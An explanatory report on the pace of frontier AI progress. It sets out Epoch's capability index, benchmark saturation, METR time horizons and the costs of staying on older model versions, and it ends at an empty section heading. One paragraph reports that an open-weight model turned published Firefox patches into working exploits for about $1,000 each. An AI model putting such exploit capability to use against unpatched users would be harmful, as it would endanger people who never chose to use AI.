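# The pace of improvement in frontier AI models and the cost of running outdated versions

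## What it means for a model to be months behind

Services such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large AI models, which are programs that companies train on huge collections of text, images and code to answer questions, write software, analyse documents and do other tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that building a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. Such a model does not stay in the lead for long. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 in April, according to the release table of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the field. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, released three versions of its Opus model between November and April.

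A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability available at a given date. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by what the models can do, sets no threshold for size or computing power, and adds that the boundary moves with the technology. A model can therefore drop out of the frontier without changing, because someone else has released a better one. An old version works about as well in December as it did in June, but its user misses whatever newer models do better, which may matter a lot or not at all, depending on the work.

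### Versions, tiers and access

A version is one fixed result of training, with its own name and often a date. OpenAI's "gpt-5-2025-08-07", for example, is the GPT-5 of 7 August 2025. Anthropic's newer names carry no date, but according to its *Model IDs and versioning*, each still refers to a single set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's responses. An improved model gets a new name. Other names can refer to different versions over time. Google offers names containing "latest", which it redirects to each new release after two weeks' notice by email, so a customer's software can switch to a different model without the customer changing anything.

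A tier is a class of size and price within a generation. In November 2026 Anthropic had four tiers. Its *Models overview* matches each to a kind of work: Claude Fable 5.2 for the most demanding reasoning, Opus 5.5 for long coding and office tasks, Sonnet 5.5 for a balance of speed and quality, and Haiku 5.5 for simple jobs in bulk, such as sorting messages. OpenAI's *Models* lists GPT-5.6 in three sizes, Sol, Terra and Luna. Earlier OpenAI generations had "mini" and "nano" models below the main one and "Pro" variants above it. OpenAI describes the Pro variants as giving smarter and more precise answers. Google instead uses "Pro" for its large tier, above Flash and Flash-Lite.

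Developers charge business customers by the token, the unit of text a model reads and writes. A hundred tokens are about 75 English words, according to OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?*. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million tokens of output. Haiku 5.5 starts at one eightieth of those prices.

Most people use models through a chat app, where the company decides which model answers. According to OpenAI's release notes, when GPT-5.6 Sol came to ChatGPT in July 2026, eligible paying subscribers got it and free users did not, so two people who both "use ChatGPT" may be using models of different ages. Programmers instead connect their own software to a model through an application programming interface (API) and specify the version they want. OpenAI's API accepts requests for both GPT-6 Astra and a July 2024 version of GPT-4o mini. Chat apps and APIs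 like these give access to closed models, which run only on the developer's or a partner's service. Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model.

Any of these models can also serve as the core of an agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses that word for an AI that plans towards a goal and carries out a many-step task, creating files or acting on the web, with little or no human oversight. An agent depends more on its model than a chat does, because an early mistake can spoil every later step.

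### Why one test score cannot show the pace

Developers and outside researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) likens benchmarks to standardized tests and profiles Moritz Hardt, who wrote a book on the subject and considers them fundamentally broken but fixable. One of their faults is that they become less useful over time.

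*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) counts a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest anyone has observed. The researchers divide the difference between the best and fifth-best scores by the margin of error expected for a test of that size, then convert the result into an index from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the leaders are indistinguishable. Of 60 well-known language benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or more. That count depends on a judgement about how much credit to give a test for being long. When the researchers varied that judgement, fewer than a quarter of the benchmarks stayed in the same band of the index, although their ranking hardly changed. Newer benchmarks were only somewhat less likely to be saturated, at about 43% of those less than two years old, compared with about 55% of those more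 than five years old.

Scores near the ceiling can also hide differences that a user would notice. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on deliberately easy questions, and the best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When models got credit only for succeeding consistently across repeated tries and four closely related questions, the same five scored between 80.5% and 92.4%.

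Benchmarks also fail to distinguish between models that are too weak for them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that the first GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much better. On WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, two strong models from 2024 and 2025 would both score near the top. A benchmark therefore measures progress only while the best models score in its middle range, and they can pass through that range quickly. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) cites a case in which models went from 33% (near guessing) to 70% (expert level) on doctoral-level science questions within 15 months.

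Percentage scores are an awkward measure of progress even in the middle range. A rise from 50% to 58% removes about a sixth of the errors, while a rise from 90% to 98%, also eight points, removes four fifths. Developers also stop reporting results on old tests. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no score for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which several frontier models had passed 90%. Saturation is the likely reason, though developers may also omit results because of cost or marketing. Tracking progress over several years therefore requires combining many benchmarks, as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does, or using a different unit.

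### Age, gap and lag

"Months behind" can refer to several quantities, and they often disagree. A model's age is the time since its own release. Its gap is the difference in score between it and the best model on the same date. Its lag is the time between the date when some model first reached a score and the date when the model in question reached it:

lag = D − T(S)

Here S is the model's score, D is its release date, and T(S) is the earliest date on which any model scored at least S. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) does the same subtraction to compare open-weight models with closed ones but calls the result a "gap", so it helps to check which quantity a published figure measures.

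Suppose that five invented models exist on 1 November, all scored on the same scale:

| Model | Released | Score | Age | Gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 1 January | 100 | 10 months | 30 points | 0 |
| Birch | 1 July | 110 | 4 months | 20 points | 0 |
| Cedar | 1 October | 130 | 1 month | 0 | 0 |
| Elm | 1 November | 110 | 0 | 20 points | 4 months |
| Fir | 1 November | 111 | 0 | 19 points | 1 month |

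Elm came out today and is already behind, because Birch reached 110 in July. Developers often release models like this, usually because they are smaller and cheaper. GPT-5.4 mini, released in March 2026, has a lower ECI score than the full-size GPT-5 had the previous August, so it was at least seven months behind when it came out. That comparison uses central estimates, and their margins of error overlap.

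Birch and Elm have the same score, so on this measure they serve their users equally well, even though one is old with no lag and the other is new with a lag of four months. Adding age to lag gives the time since that level of performance first existed, which is four months for both. Ash's lag of zero means only that it led the field on the day it came out, so somebody still running it can be months behind.

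The lag can also change sharply with small differences in score. Fir beats Elm by a single point, hardly more than noise on most tests, but its lag is three months shorter because no model had scored above 110 until Cedar arrived in October. The frontier rises in steps, so scores just above and just below a step give very different lags. The gap, by contrast, doesn't measure time. Without Cedar and Fir, Elm would have tied with Birch for the lead, with a gap of zero but still a lag of four months. If a model scoring 150 comes out in January, Elm's gap will double to 40 points, but its lag will stay the same because the formula fixes it on the day Elm is released.

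*How far do open weights trail the frontier* presents the gap as the vertical distance between two curves on a chart of best scores over time, and the lag as the horizontal distance. Both measures are useful. For instance, Epoch AI puts the best open-weight models of 2026 an average of 8 ECI points and four months behind the closed ones.

### What an outdated version can cost

A model can be months behind, or points behind on a benchmark, without its user losing anything. Someone who uses a model to sort email into five folders, for example, may lose nothing by running a two-year-old version. When there is a loss, it can take four forms, each of which requires different evidence.

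The most obvious effect of using an older model is that it fails some tasks a newer one completes. Lost time is harder to see, because both models finish the job but the older one needs more attempts and more correction. If the newer model produces a usable draft nine times in ten and the older one eight, an analyst using the older model has twice as many drafts to repair. Benchmark scores do not include the hours spent on those repairs.

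A customer who never changes the model setting may also be paying more for the same or worse results. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* labels that model "legacy" and prices it at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 25% more than the newer Fable 5.2. Claude Opus 4.1, from August 2025, is still on Anthropic's price list at $15 and $75, while Opus 5.5 costs $4 and $20. These prices are per token, not per task, so a newer model that writes longer responses can cancel out the saving.

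The risk from other people's models is different because it does not depend on which AI model the victim uses, if any. According to an October 2026 report summarized in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, could take security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet delivered to users and turn them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Anyone browsing with an unpatched Firefox bears that risk, even if they never use AI, and a defender who checks code with last year's model faces a similar one.

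Switching to a newer model, however, takes work. OpenAI warns, in an API reference that Apidog reproduces, that the same instructions can produce different behaviour in a new version, and it advises customers to stay on a fixed version and build their own tests. A business that has tuned its software to one model must run those tests again, rewrite whatever no longer works and sometimes repeat an internal approval. OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises at least six months' notice before the retirement of a generally available model, barring safety or compliance concerns, so that customers can evaluate, test and move to a replacement. Six months is longer than the interval between the GPT releases at the start of this section, so a customer who repeated the whole process for every release would never finish.

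Users of closed models can't put off upgrading indefinitely, though, because the developer may shut the old version down. In June 2026, OpenAI told users of the August 2025 GPT-5 that it would shut the model down on 11 December, and recommended GPT-5.6 Sol as a replacement. By the time that date approached, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* described Astra as the company's most capable model, so a customer who followed the recommendation would move from one overtaken version to another. That may still be the sensible choice, given Astra's price of $10 and $50 per million tokens. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it for as long as the hardware lasts.

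This raises three questions. How fast do frontier models improve, measured in a unit that stays meaningful over several years? How much does a user lose by running a version several months old, after accounting for what it takes to switch? And how does the pace of improvement affect laws and safety reviews, which take months or years to write and carry out?

A legal definition of a frontier model needs a fixed threshold, even though the frontier keeps moving. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that California's Senate Bill 53 defines a frontier model as any foundation model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A model above that threshold remains a frontier model in law even after others overtake it, while a better model trained with less computation does not count if it falls below the threshold. Testing rules face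 the same problem. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July 2026 that frontier models were already outpacing the benchmarks for hacking ability, with a US deadline for new testing standards due on 1 August.

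## The Epoch Capabilities Index: frontier scores from 2023 to November 2026

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks into one score per model, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The benchmarks range from easy to very hard, so at least a few can separate the best models at any given time. Google DeepMind funded the research behind the method, and members of its safety team helped write the resulting paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Google's models appear in the ranking, but Epoch owns the index and publishes the code.

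### From test results to one number

Each model has a capability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, a. Together they give the score that the model should get on the benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. As capability rises, the expected score follows an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle and nearly flat close to 0% and 100%.

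A benchmark's slope determines how steep the middle of its curve is. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, which tests models on writing code for unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and a model must gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on it. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and the same improvement takes about 13 points. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains such differences as a trade-off between precision and range. A test whose questions are all about equally hard is very sensitive to models near that level and to no others. A wider spread of difficulty allows a test to compare many more models, but less precisely, because it has few questions at each level.

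Most models have taken only some of the 41 tests. Epoch fits the index to the available scores without filling in the missing ones. Models that took several tests make it possible to compare models that took different tests. Suppose model X scored 50% on test A, model Y scored 50% on test B, and neither took the other's test. If a third model scored 80% on A and 30% on B, then B is the harder test and Y is probably the better model. With a slope of 0.2 for both tests, the formula puts Y about 11 points ahead of X.

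Epoch's software estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once by finding values that make the observed scores likely. This produces a range of plausible values for each model, and Epoch publishes the average with a 90% interval. A model needs at least four results between 10% and 90% to get a score, because results near the ends of the curve are weak evidence of how good it is. The fit does not use release dates, developers or training compute, so it does not favour newer models.

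The fit alone does not determine the size of a unit, so Epoch stretches and shifts the results to give Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150. One ECI point is therefore a twentieth of the distance between those two models. Because their scores are fixed, they have no margin of error, and every other model's margin describes its position relative to them.

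### What a gap of eight points does

The gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 is about 8 points. What that means for a user depends on the task, as the formula shows for two models at 150 and 158 and four invented benchmarks, each with a slope of 0.2:

| Difficulty of the benchmark | Score of a model at 150 | Score of a model at 158 |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 99.75% | 99.95% |
| 140 | 88% | 97% |
| 154 | 31% | 69% |
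| 170 | 2% | 8% |

On the easiest benchmark, the weaker model fails about one task in 400 and the stronger one about one in 2,000. Someone who sorts a few dozen emails a day would hardly notice the difference. At a difficulty of 154, close to the limit of both models, the stronger one completes more than twice as many tasks, which may make some jobs worth delegating that weren't before. On the hardest benchmark, both models fail most tasks.

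The 8-point difference multiplies the odds of success by about five in every row. This barely changes the success rate where success is already almost certain or still very unlikely. A company that processes millions of simple documents might still care about the first row, because its failures would fall by four fifths.

### Fourteen points a year

GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and led the index for almost a year, until Claude 3 Opus passed it by a third of a point. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) called this GPT-4's "record run". In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in a long series of intermediate steps before answering. New records then came faster and by larger margins.

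In September 2026, Epoch AI fitted separate straight lines to the scores of non-reasoning and reasoning models, using only models that led their group at release. The line for the ten non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 (February 2025), rises by 6 points a year. The line for the thirteen reasoning models, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026), rises by 14 points a year.

At 14 points a year, the frontier gains 7 points in six months. If the best model scores 50% today on a benchmark with a slope of 0.2, the best model in six months should score about 80%. On WeirdML, which has a gentler slope, the same gain should raise the top score from 50% to about 64%. This rate also explains why benchmarks saturate so quickly. The frontier now goes from 20% to 80% on a test like ARC-AGI in about 11 months, which would have taken more than two years at 6 points a year.

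Individual models scatter around the trend line, and each score has its own margin of error, often about 3 points either way. Epoch accounted for both by refitting the trend to 500 resampled versions of the data and adding the scatter. The line gives a score of 162 for the date of Claude Fable 5's release, with a 90% interval from 159 to 167. That interval spans almost seven months of progress, so the trend is a poor guide to the score of any one release, even if it describes progress over two years well.

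### How often the record falls

These are the thirteen record-setting reasoning models:

| Model | Release | ECI | Days since previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 136.6 | – |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 144.6 | 104 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.1 | 16 |
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | 147.5 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 58 |
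| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.3 | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.1 | 42 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 155.1 | 23 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 156.2 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 158.6 | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.7 | 49 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 | 47 |

The first and last records are 635 days apart, so a new record came every 53 days on average. At that rate, models would typically break the record three or four times during the six months' notice that OpenAI promises before it retires a model.

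Several of these records are too narrow to mean much. GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.3 points, and Claude Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8, far less than the margins of error. If a new record had to beat the last one by at least 2 points, only eight models would qualify, about one every 84 days. Developers can also produce more records by releasing the same progress in smaller steps, so the slope of the line is a better measure of pace than the number of records.

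Five of the thirteen record-setting models are OpenAI's "Pro" versions, which cost more and which most customers don't use. Without those five, eleven models would have set records over the same period, because the standard GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 would each have taken the lead on release. The average wait between records would rise to 64 days, and a straight line through the eleven scores would climb by about 13 points a year instead of 14.

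People who use only standard versions mainly get similar capability later. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, scored 161.1, slightly below GPT-5.5 Pro's score from eleven weeks earlier. The best model is not always the more expensive one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, notes that Claude Fable 5.2 is considerably cheaper than Fable 5.1 and up to 30% faster, but that it will not be appreciably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes.

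### The forecast for November 2026

Epoch's September analysis included weekly forecasts through the end of the year. Its forecast for 5 November was 167.7, with a 90% interval from 164.2 to 173.7. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that it scored 174, above the previous high of 169 set by GPT-6 Astra.

Fable 5.2 therefore landed 6 points above the line, at the edge of the interval. On trend, the frontier would not have reached 174 until mid-April 2027. About one record in twenty should land above such an interval even if the pace hasn't changed, and Bogaart and colleagues call the score "just one data point". By contrast, when Epoch took its data on 1 September, no model had beaten Claude Fable 5's June score, and the frontier was almost 3 points below the line.

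The forecast and the score also come from different versions of the index. Shortly before Fable 5.2 came out, Epoch replaced its older statistical fit with a Bayesian one, which estimates a full probability distribution for every model's score. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says the new method gives better-justified margins of error and allows direct comparisons between models. For example, it gives GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Fable 5.1. The change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about 1 point on average. That is small compared with 6 points, but enough to determine whether Fable 5.2 was just inside or just outside the interval.

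In *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, Tim H (2026) objects to how the new method treats perfect scores. Epoch uses a statistical distribution that cannot handle them, so it replaces 100% with 99.9%. A different cut-off would be just as defensible and could change the results. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.2, an expected score of 99.9% corresponds to a model 35 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99.99% corresponds to one 46 points above it. The strongest models are the most likely to get perfect scores, so the choice may affect the top of the ranking.

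Scores shift even when the method stays the same, because each new result changes the estimates of difficulty and slope that all scores depend on. In Epoch's table compiled from data up to December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 and GPT-5.2 scored 152.0. By September 2026, Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.1 and GPT-5.2 scored 153.3, so their order had reversed though neither model had changed. Anyone who cites an ECI score should therefore give the date they looked it up.

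These corrections are all much smaller than the gap between the newest models and those that many customers still run. Someone who keeps the August 2025 GPT-5 until OpenAI shuts it down on 11 December 2026 will be using a model 24 points behind Fable 5.2, a larger gap than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. On a benchmark where Fable 5.2 scores 90%, the formula predicts a GPT-5 score of about 7% if the slope is 0.2 and about 57% if the slope is the same as WeirdML's.

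### Did progress speed up, and when?

The date and size of the apparent acceleration, from 6 to 14 points a year, depend on how one draws the lines. In an earlier analysis of 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, Epoch AI fitted two lines that had to meet at a bend. The best fit placed the bend at 8 April 2024, with a slope of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after it. The 90% intervals were wide: 6 to 11 points a year for the first slope, 13 to 18 for the second, and March 2023 to August 2024 for the bend.

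That date is hard to reconcile with the view that reasoning models caused the acceleration, since even the end of the interval falls before the first ones were released. The requirement that the lines meet probably explains much of the mismatch. In the September 2026 fit, which has no such requirement, the line for reasoning models starts almost 5 points above the other line, a jump equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate. Two lines that have to meet can't represent a jump, so they bend early. The September line for reasoning models, extended backwards, crosses the other in February 2024, seven months before any reasoning model came out.

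Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) allows for such a jump and covers four measures: the ECI, the research organization METR's time horizon (the length of task a model can finish), an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index of WeirdML results. For each measure, the researchers compared eight curves, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that rises to infinity at a finite date. They fitted every curve to the early data, checked how well it predicted the following six months, then added one more data point and repeated the test. This guards against choosing a curve merely because it is flexible enough to fit past results.

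Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions overall, and the reasoning line was two to three times as steep. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the researchers could not determine a precise rate. They also repeated the analysis with daily values filled in between releases, to avoid mistaking more frequent releases for faster progress, and reached the same broad conclusions.

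WeirdML was the exception, as a single straight line fitted it best. On this test, models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers have not focused their recent training on such conditions. If so, the acceleration is real but confined to the kinds of work that developers train for. Epoch also notes that the WeirdML data cover only about a year before reasoning models arrived. That may be too little to reveal a change, in which case WeirdML is weak evidence either way.

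The three measures that accelerated overlap, so they are weaker evidence than three independent measures would be. All three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, and the mathematics index shares some tests with the ECI. Both fields are well suited to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, because a computer can check the answers. Epoch warns that AI progress may not have sped up as much on work whose quality is harder to check. A lawyer or a teacher therefore has less reason than a programmer to assume that a model from last year is 14 points worse for their purposes.

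### What the index leaves out

A different set of benchmarks would produce different scores. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate versions for mathematics, software engineering and computer security. A model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics tests as a typical model with an overall score of 160, but worse elsewhere. Epoch had to add 34 benchmarks for the security version because the general index contains almost none on the subject. These versions can show that a model is unusually good in one field, but not which field is advancing fastest, because Epoch scales them all to rise at the same overall pace.

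The ECI barely captures some abilities, such as learning from experience. In July 2026 Epoch introduced EBR-bench, which tests this ability with a complex board game, and found that AI struggled. A high ECI score also doesn't guarantee useful work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's staff. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

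Developers can train models for widely watched tests or publish only their best results. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges both problems. Epoch limits selective reporting by running many of the tests itself and collecting results from independent rankings, but it has no similar way to correct for models tuned to particular benchmarks.

The units are also open to doubt. Epoch intends a 10-point gain to be equally impressive from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150, but this depends on the assumption that every benchmark follows the same type of S-curve. A scale with its upper part stretched, and the curves bent to match, would fit the same test results equally well. It would also change the rates of 6 and 14 points a year and the ratio between them, on which the case for an acceleration partly rests.

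Stretching the scale would not change the order of the models or the dates on which they set records, however. A model that matches the best score from five months ago would still match it in any units, so the lag in time is a more robust measure than the gap in points. By Epoch's rough conversion, 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index began.

### Steady progress and AI-assisted research

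AI companies keep similar indices, which can include models and tests that outsiders never see. Anthropic adapted Epoch's method for its safety evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, combining internal and public benchmarks, according to an online summary titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Such an index can show whether AI has begun to speed up its own development. If it has, past trends would be a poor guide to future progress.

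Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute, and the laboratory's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and more investment in the organization.

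In an interview published on 29 November, by contrast, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build its successors) a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The News International covered the interview in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

The two statements are compatible. AI can do a growing share of the research while the index climbs at the same rate, if each further point takes more work than the last. The growth in hardware suggests that it does. Bogaart and colleagues report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, while the trend in ECI scores has stayed nearly linear. If so, AI assistance helps keep progress steady, and progress would speed up only if that assistance grew faster than the difficulty. Kavukcuoglu may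 also have had newer results in mind than those behind the October report.

In simulations, Epoch AI could reliably detect a doubling of the pace of improvement within two to three months. If such a doubling began with Claude Fable 5.2, it should be visible in the scores of later releases by February 2027.

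## METR's time horizon: the length of task a model can finish

The time horizon measures many of the same models as the ECI, but in hours of human work. Hours are easier to picture than ECI points, which have no meaning outside the index. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, introduced the measure in March 2025 and has since revised both the tasks and the statistics.

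### How METR gets from human hours to a horizon

The January 2026 task set has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and computer security. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. An engineer's review, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, gives the example of speeding up a Python program with a graphics processor, which takes a specialist about eight hours. A program scores each attempt as a success or a failure.

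According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people who set the times are professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models and work as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of the task. Each model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

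chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the same S-curve as in the ECI, with the logarithm of human time in place of an estimated difficulty. The 80% horizon on the same curve is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

A model's 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. When GPT-5 came out, METR put its 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Those figures imply a slope of about 0.8, so doubling a task's length cuts the odds of success by a little over 40%. On that curve, GPT-5 would succeed at 66% of one-hour tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks.

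A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success varies from task to task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so trying again helps with only some of the failures. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the task takes a person. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

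### From seven months to 131 days

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By August 2025 the pace looked faster. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for that year, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically.

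In January 2026 METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53 others. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* compares the doubling times under the two sets, with 95% intervals where METR gave them:

| Models released | Older set, 170 tasks | Revised set, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
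| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row hardly tests the revision, because METR reused its old estimates for the models from before 2023. In the second row, the difference between 165 and 131 days comes mostly from the change in tasks. The new set lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%. This made the trend line steeper, although none of the models had changed. METR considers the new set better but acknowledges that it measures a slightly different quantity.

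The speed-up doesn't depend on the revision. Under both sets, the doubling time since 2024 is about a third shorter than the doubling time since 2023, which fits the acceleration in ECI scores.

### What age costs at these rates

If the frontier horizon doubles every d days, then after m days it is 2^(m/d) times longer. A model that led the field when it came out 182 days ago should therefore handle tasks about 2.6 times shorter than the newest model can, if d is 131 days. If d is 213 days, or seven months, the factor is 1.8. Other ages and rates give these factors:

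| Doubling time | 91 days old | 182 days old | 365 days old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 2.0 | 4.1 | 17 |
| 131 days | 1.6 | 2.6 | 6.9 |
| 165 days | 1.5 | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| 213 days | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.3 |

The factors apply only to models that were at the frontier on release, with a lag of zero.

A horizon 2.6 times shorter, like a gap in ECI points, lowers the success rate most on tasks near the limit of what the models can do. Suppose that both models have GPT-5's slope of about 0.8. On a task that the newest model completes 50% of the time, the six-month-old model succeeds about 31% of the time. When the newest model's success rate is 80%, the older one's is about 65%, and when the newest model's is 99%, the older one's is about 98%. In all three cases, the older model fails less than 2.6 times as often as the newest.

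METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives some support to the assumption of a common slope. It tested about a dozen ways of fitting the data, and a single slope for all models gave the best predictions for tasks left out of the fit. A common slope implies that the factors in the table hold for the 80% horizon as well as the 50% one.

METR has also tried to measure how much working time a newer model saves. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) reports a pilot with one research task, in which people using Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6, a model about four months older, achieved in eight.

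### Uncertain lengths and few long tasks

The time horizons of recent models have very wide margins of error. In February 2026, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is about 12 times the bottom, a difference equal to 16 months of progress if horizons double every 131 days.

The main reason is a shortage of long tasks. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, people completed only 5 while being timed, and METR estimated the length of the other 26. On tasks with both an estimate and a measured time, METR found that 80% of estimates were within a factor of four of the measured time. Some of the tasks that look longest are probably shorter than estimated, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. METR's rough correction would lower those horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out any reduction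 from zero to 60%.

A handful of tasks can also change a model's measured horizon. Without the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 12 hours to just over seven, almost entirely because of a few machine-learning tasks on which it did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them. *How to game the METR plot* describes a similar problem with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours but had a horizon of only 59 minutes because it failed every task of two to four hours.

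Because of how the curve is fitted, better performance can even lower a model's 50% horizon. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to nine. In the real data, a few failures on very easy tasks make the curve slope gently, so it falls to 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures made the curve steeper. It also raised the 80% horizon to over two hours, almost double its previous value.

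Many of these errors affect old and new models alike, so they do less harm to the age calculation. If every horizon is twice as long as it should be, the doubling time is still right. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied the treatment of the human times and found that horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. One untested possibility is that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, which would make the lengths of those tasks too short compared with the rest and the estimated doubling time wrong.

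Doublings of the time horizon may not all represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimates how hard each task is for AI and compares this with the time it takes humans. Difficulty barely increases with length between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models crossed that range between GPT-4, with a horizon of about 4 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of about an hour. Part of the rapid growth since 2023 may therefore reflect a modest gain in ability. But Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, and the later growth from one hour to 12 took place where difficulty does rise with length.

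### Passing the tests and doing the job

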